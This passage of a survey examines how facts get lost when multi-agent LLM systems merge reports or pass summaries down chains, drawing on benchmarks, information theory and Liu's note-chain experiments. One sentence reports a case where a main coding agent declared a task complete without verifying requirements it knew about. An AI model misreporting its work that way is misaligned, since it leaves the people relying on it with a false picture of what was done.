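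Even a perfect version would prevent only the 47 losses at the merge, not the 22 before it. GPT 4.1 mini's teams would deliver the marker in at most 31 of 45 converging tasks instead of 20, assuming later agents passed it on. A version that relies on the synthesizer to list the constraints could still lose some, because the model that left a rule out of the plan may also leave it out of the list.

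A program can do the copying instead. In *WorkflowOps* (2026), software joins the incoming reports as labeled sections and records where each came from, so nothing is lost when they are merged. The next agent still has to write one document from them, and it can leave out a requirement. The system in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) has an agent condense several readers' findings into a short report and keep the identifiers of their sources. Someone can use these to check the findings in the report, but they don't reveal when a finding has been left out.

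The merging prompt in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tells the synthesizer to "Count evidence, not trajectories", so that one clear tool result outweighs many agents that reached another answer by reasoning alone. This could have helped A, whose diagnosis rests on a measurement. It is less suited to a retention rule, which is an instruction, not a tool result.

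*Maat* (2026) places fixed checks at each handoff, the point where one agent's text becomes the next agent's input. The checks test whether required fields are present and whether names stay consistent between agents. They could catch a missing registry rule if someone had listed the registry as a required field. But a developer who knows the rule in advance can also put it in the last agent's instructions, where merging the reports can't remove it.

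The most similar method that has been tested is the evidence-forwarding program by Siboni and colleagues, but they did not test whether it keeps requirements in a merged plan.

### Withheld and ignored information in ordinary failures

AgentCollabBench plants a requirement and tracks what happens to it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead analyzed 1,642 records of runs by seven existing multi-agent systems. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. Experts helped develop the types by reading 150 of the records, and a language model then labeled the full collection.

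Two of the types match the losses in converging teams. "Information withholding" means an agent has relevant information but doesn't pass it on, as when the first agent never writes the marker. "Ignored other agent's input" means an agent doesn't take into account something it received from another agent, as when the synthesizer leaves the marker out.

Both types were rare, at 0.85% and 1.9% of the failures. These figures are compatible with the results from AgentCollabBench because the denominators differ. Mazumder and colleagues put a requirement at risk in every task and counted how often it disappeared. Cemri and colleagues calculated each type's share of all failures, including those in which agents repeated finished steps or disobeyed the task's instructions. Many of the failed runs may have contained no fact that only one agent held.

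Withheld information is also hard to recognize in a record. A labeler has to know what an agent could have said, and has little reason to search when the merged plan looks complete. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can have several causes, so the same gap in a report can fall under different types of failure. Researchers can locate the loss if they plant a marker, because they then know what to search for.

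The frequency of each type depends heavily on the task. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST definitions to conversations among small Qwen and Gemma models, partly on HiddenBench, where every agent has private facts. GPT-5-mini, which labeled the conversations, identified withholding in 18.5% of them. This is a share of conversations, not failures, so it is not directly comparable with 0.85%. After the models were trained to collaborate, they ignored their teammates' input less often, but withholding was almost unchanged at 18.7%. Training agents to use what they receive may therefore not make them share more.

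Reports from working systems describe similar losses. *MULTILOOP* (2026) lists a failure in which search agents find the right data separately but do not combine it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding agents that never received all the requirements for their part of the job. In one case, the main agent declared the task complete without verifying requirements it knew about.

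## Losses when one agent's summary becomes the next agent's input

Information can also disappear without any merging. Suppose A writes a note about the patient for a second agent, which writes a shorter note for a third, and the third chooses the treatment. A's note gives the cortisol value, but the second note mentions only an abnormal blood test. The third agent cannot tell which test it was or what it showed.

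### The limit on what a later agent can know

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit for such chains. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X* be the source, *M* a message about it, and *Z* anything an agent writes after reading only *M*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*)

A later agent that sees only the message therefore can't know more about the source than the message contains, however capable it is. The third agent may know from training which blood tests are often abnormal in dizzy patients, but it can't work out this patient's cortisol level.

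Losses can accumulate in a chain where each agent summarizes the previous agent's summary. Suppose a file contains 100 facts, and each summary keeps a random 80% of the facts its writer reads. The first summary has 80 facts, the second 64 and the third about 51 (0.8³ = 0.512). If each writer reads the original file instead, the third summary has 80 facts. It can also include facts that the first two left out, which is impossible in the chain.

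Real losses aren't random, and the theorem doesn't give their size. An agent can copy a short note word for word and lose nothing. The theorem also applies only when the later agent learns about the source solely through the message, not when it can reopen the patient's file, ask A or repeat the test.

### Eight agents learning one set of rules

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps but doesn't explain how they work. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has already made one other move. An agent that takes too long loses.

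Each attempt earns up to five marks, the fifth for reaching the goal. Every attempt starts from a different layout, so a useful note has to state the rules, because a list of moves that worked last time won't help the next player.

The rules of each game fit in 300 characters. All six models averaged at least 4.6 marks when given a note of that length written by the game's designer. So when a chain of agents does badly, it is not because the rules are too long to write down or too hard to follow.

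The main comparison is between one agent that plays eight times and remembers everything, and a chain of eight agents that each play once. Each agent in the chain reads a 300-character note from its predecessor, plays, and writes a new note based on that note and its own attempt. The table gives average marks. The two middle columns cover attempts five to eight, and the last column is the share of the single agent's learning that the chain failed to match.

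| Model | No information | Chain of notes | One agent | Designer's note | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

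Every model learned less in the chain than as a single agent making repeated attempts. By its eighth agent, the chain had reached the score that a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 attempts, depending on the model.

Liu adapted the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people who left messages for one another learned video games about as well as individuals with unlimited attempts. That result doesn't show that people lose less information than models, because Liu's agents faced a new layout each time and many of the games took more than one attempt to understand.

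### Summaries of summaries

Two more kinds of chain show where the loss arises. In the first, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier attempts instead of a note. In the second, each agent again played from a 300-character note, but the agent writing the note could read the complete record. Liu ran both on the ten games where each of three models had lost the most. Comparing the chains divides the loss, in marks, into three parts:

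| Model | Writing each note from the last one | Compressing the record once | Changing agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Changing agents did no clear harm. Fresh Astra agents that read the record did slightly better than the agent that had played all the earlier attempts. For Astra and Sol, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Giving the writer the full record recovered 82% of Astra's loss, 70% of Sol's and 40% of Terra's.

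These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked the ten games because the ordinary chain had done badly in them compared with the single agent, and part of that was presumably bad luck that new runs would not repeat. Across all 56 games, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that Sol lost, or 61%. Astra's 82% is also inflated because its negative third part reduces the total from which the percentage is calculated. Repetition caused 60% of the 1.80 marks that Astra lost to the two kinds of compression.

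Longer notes worked about as well as access to the record. On its ten games, Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65 with 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, compared with 3.47 for 300-character notes written from the record. A long note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Changing the instructions made little difference. Sol scored 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when asked to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

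According to Liu, an observation can matter before anyone knows why. For example, an agent sees a lamp blink, can't explain it and leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees the lamp in a different state but has nothing to compare it with. In the medical example, A would lose information in the same way if it left out the cortisol value because it didn't know how to interpret it.

The pattern of losses supports this. The chain lost only 0.03 marks in games that a single Sol agent solved within two attempts, 0.62 in games that took the agent three or four attempts, and 1.01 in games that took it longer or that it never solved. The weaker models lost most in games that were easy for the two strongest. In the hardest games, the weaker models learned little even with full memory, so they had little to pass on.

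Liu also had a model check each note against a list of the game's rules. Sol's notes stated 30% of the rules correctly after the first attempt and about 50% from the fifth attempt on. A correctly stated rule was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. Liu concludes that chains preserve conclusions well but are poor at reaching them.

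The first half of that conclusion overstates how well the notes retain rules. At 89% per handoff, only 44% of the rules would survive seven handoffs unless a later agent rediscovered them. If each handoff drops 11% of the stated rules and adds 14% of the missing ones, the share of rules stated levels off at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, which is close to the 50% observed. Both forgetting and slow discovery therefore seem to limit how many rules the notes contain. Some of the apparent forgetting may be grading error, however, since two grading models disagreed on 9% of their judgments.

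The data processing inequality applies to only part of this experiment. The chains keep improving because each agent also plays the game itself and so gets new information about the rules. But an agent can't recover what earlier agents saw and didn't write down.

### What a probability cannot express

Liu's experiment shows how much a chain loses. Chu and Shen separate three reasons a message may fail: its format can't express what the receiver needs, the sender leaves out the relevant fact, or the receiver has the fact but doesn't use it. They built tasks for which they could calculate the right answer exactly from all the evidence.

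In the simplest case, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the customer received. If both connectors are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it sees. Combining these reports doesn't help determine whether the customer received the right connector, but sharing the connector types would.

A larger version added capacity and operating temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three models, and passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Answering "incompatible" every time would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

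Sometimes the agents' probabilities are enough to reach the correct answer. Suppose three agents check whether a machine is faulty. All of them see the same inspection result, which makes a fault three times as likely as no fault, and each also has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent's odds are 3 × 7/3, or 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. With both Qwen models tested, this method gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. It works because the sensors' errors are independent, so each reading is useful on its own, whereas each connector type is useful only when combined with the other.

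Chu and Shen measure what the format loses as

Δ = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*)

The calculated penalty is the information that the agents' private evidence *U* would still add about the answer *Y* for a reader who already has the shared evidence *S* and the exact probabilities *P*. By the data processing inequality, it can't be negative, because the probabilities are calculated from the evidence. It is zero for the sensors and one bit for the connectors, or 0.69 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). In nine versions of another task with different amounts of built-in loss, Qwen3.5-27B's actual penalty was within 0.020 nats of the calculated one.

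Voting weighted by confidence has the same limit. The group can see from A's 95% how sure A is, but that doesn't let B combine the cortisol value with the darkened skin.

### Facts the sender omits or the receiver misses

In the earlier test with a table of service decisions, asking for the right entry first helped because the whole table did not fit into 64 tokens. Asking became unnecessary when a program wrote the table in hexadecimal, with four yes-or-no entries per character. Tables of up to 64 entries then fit, and the one-way message was right in all 50 cases sampled.

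Asking for information helps only if the request names the entry the agent needs. Gemma-4-E4B left that entry out of its request in 32 of 50 exchanges. It answered 35 questions correctly when it sent requests and 37 when the table's holder sent what fit without being asked.

An agent can also receive a complete message and still get the answer wrong. A table of 1,024 entries fits into 256 tokens in hexadecimal, but Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when it asked for the entry first, and also when it could use up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning instead of 4,096. Three errors are few, but missing information cannot explain them because the rerun with the higher limit used the same prompts. The same kind of failure may explain why a summarizing secretary improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on HiddenBench.

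### Why developers still use summaries

Developers pass on summaries because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers can get worse as irrelevant text builds up. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a second agent can read it and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that are relevant.

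*The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer's account of running several coding agents, describes a case in which the main agent received another agent's full transcript instead of a summary. A request to check on the agents added tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output to the main agent's context.

Summaries also let a system search more material than one agent could read. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search in parallel and return condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so at least some of the gain probably comes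 from the extra computation. After the lead agent writes its report, a separate agent searches the documents for passages that support each claim. The description doesn't suggest that this agent also looks for findings the report left out.

Rewriting every summary from the full record would require more reading. If each of Liu's eight attempts produces a record of the same length, the writers in the ordinary chain read eight records in total, while writers with access to everything read 1 + 2 + … + 8, or 36. In long projects, the full record may not fit into the model's context window.

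Anthropic's engineers describe such losses in their own and their customers' systems but do not measure them. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a subagent that finds a security flaw relevant to another subagent's work. The lead agent has to recognize the connection and pass the finding on, and after several such handoffs, "critical details are often lost or summarized away". *Building multi-agent systems*, also from Anthropic, compares the process to the game of telephone. It recommends having the agent that writes a piece of software also write the tests, because that agent already knows why it made its choices.

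A system can also give agents short summaries while keeping the original available. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that records every event in a permanent log outside the model's context. The agent can reread selected parts, such as the events just before an error. The stated reason is that developers can't easily predict which details later steps will need. *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, similarly recommends that agents pass on a file's location instead of retelling its contents. The slides list source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first losses in a summary of a summary, but give no data for that order.

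With such a log, the data processing inequality no longer limits what the next agent can find out. But the agent still has to open the log, and it has little reason to if the summary looks complete, as the AgentCollabBench plan did without its 97-day rule.

### Checking summaries against their sources

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a program that automates that check when summarizing large collections of documents. A language model extracts short claims from every document, sorts them into themes and summarizes each theme. It then compares each summary with the theme's claims and marks any that are missing. In another call, the model rewrites the summary to include them.

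Morrissey reports one full run on 152 documents about industrial policy. It took 14 hours and cost about $300. The model extracted 17,752 claims. The check flagged 14,008 omissions in the first round of summaries and 15,657 in the fifth. The number stayed high partly because the program wrote new summaries in each round, discarding its earlier insertions. The check was also deliberately strict and could flag a claim that a summary had expressed in more general terms.

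Morrissey didn't measure how many claims reached the final report or compare that report with an ordinary summary, so we don't know how much the reinsertion helped or how many of the flagged omissions were real.

The citation results are easier to interpret. When the model rewrote the summaries to insert claims, it dropped about a third of the citations. Morrissey then gave it a list of the missing citations and told it to add them all, but in testing it added only about a third. In the final version of the program, the model proposed individual edits and ordinary code applied them. The finished report cites 137 sources. Repairing a summary thus caused new losses when the model had to rewrite the whole text, much as agents in DelibTrace lost facts when they rewrote their posts.

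### Passing on messages from further back

*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent the original messages of agents up to two steps back, so it can compare a retelling with the source. To limit the length, a small model merges pairs of similar messages into one less than half their combined length. It writes five versions of each merged message, and the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the originals.

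With seven agents running on Gemma-2-27B, an older model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 79.1% in the groups with the fewest connections. In groups where each agent read all the agents before it, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.3%. The larger gain in the groups with the fewest connections is consistent with original messages helping most where agents otherwise depend on retellings. Adding messages from three steps back did not consistently improve accuracy further.

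The evidence is weaker for larger models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the reported scores imply one more correct answer out of 285 on MMLU and two more out of 280 on MMLU-Pro, while using 17% to 23% more input tokens. In large groups, merging reduced the amount of text agents had to read, but it was slow, taking about 80 seconds for a single question with seven Gemma agents.

Guan and colleagues measured only accuracy, on benchmarks where every agent gets the whole question, so their results don't show whether a fact held by only one agent is more likely to survive. The merging step could even remove such a fact. Two reports that are identical except for one data-retention rule would be obvious candidates for merging, and the merged report could omit the rule and still count as close in meaning to both.
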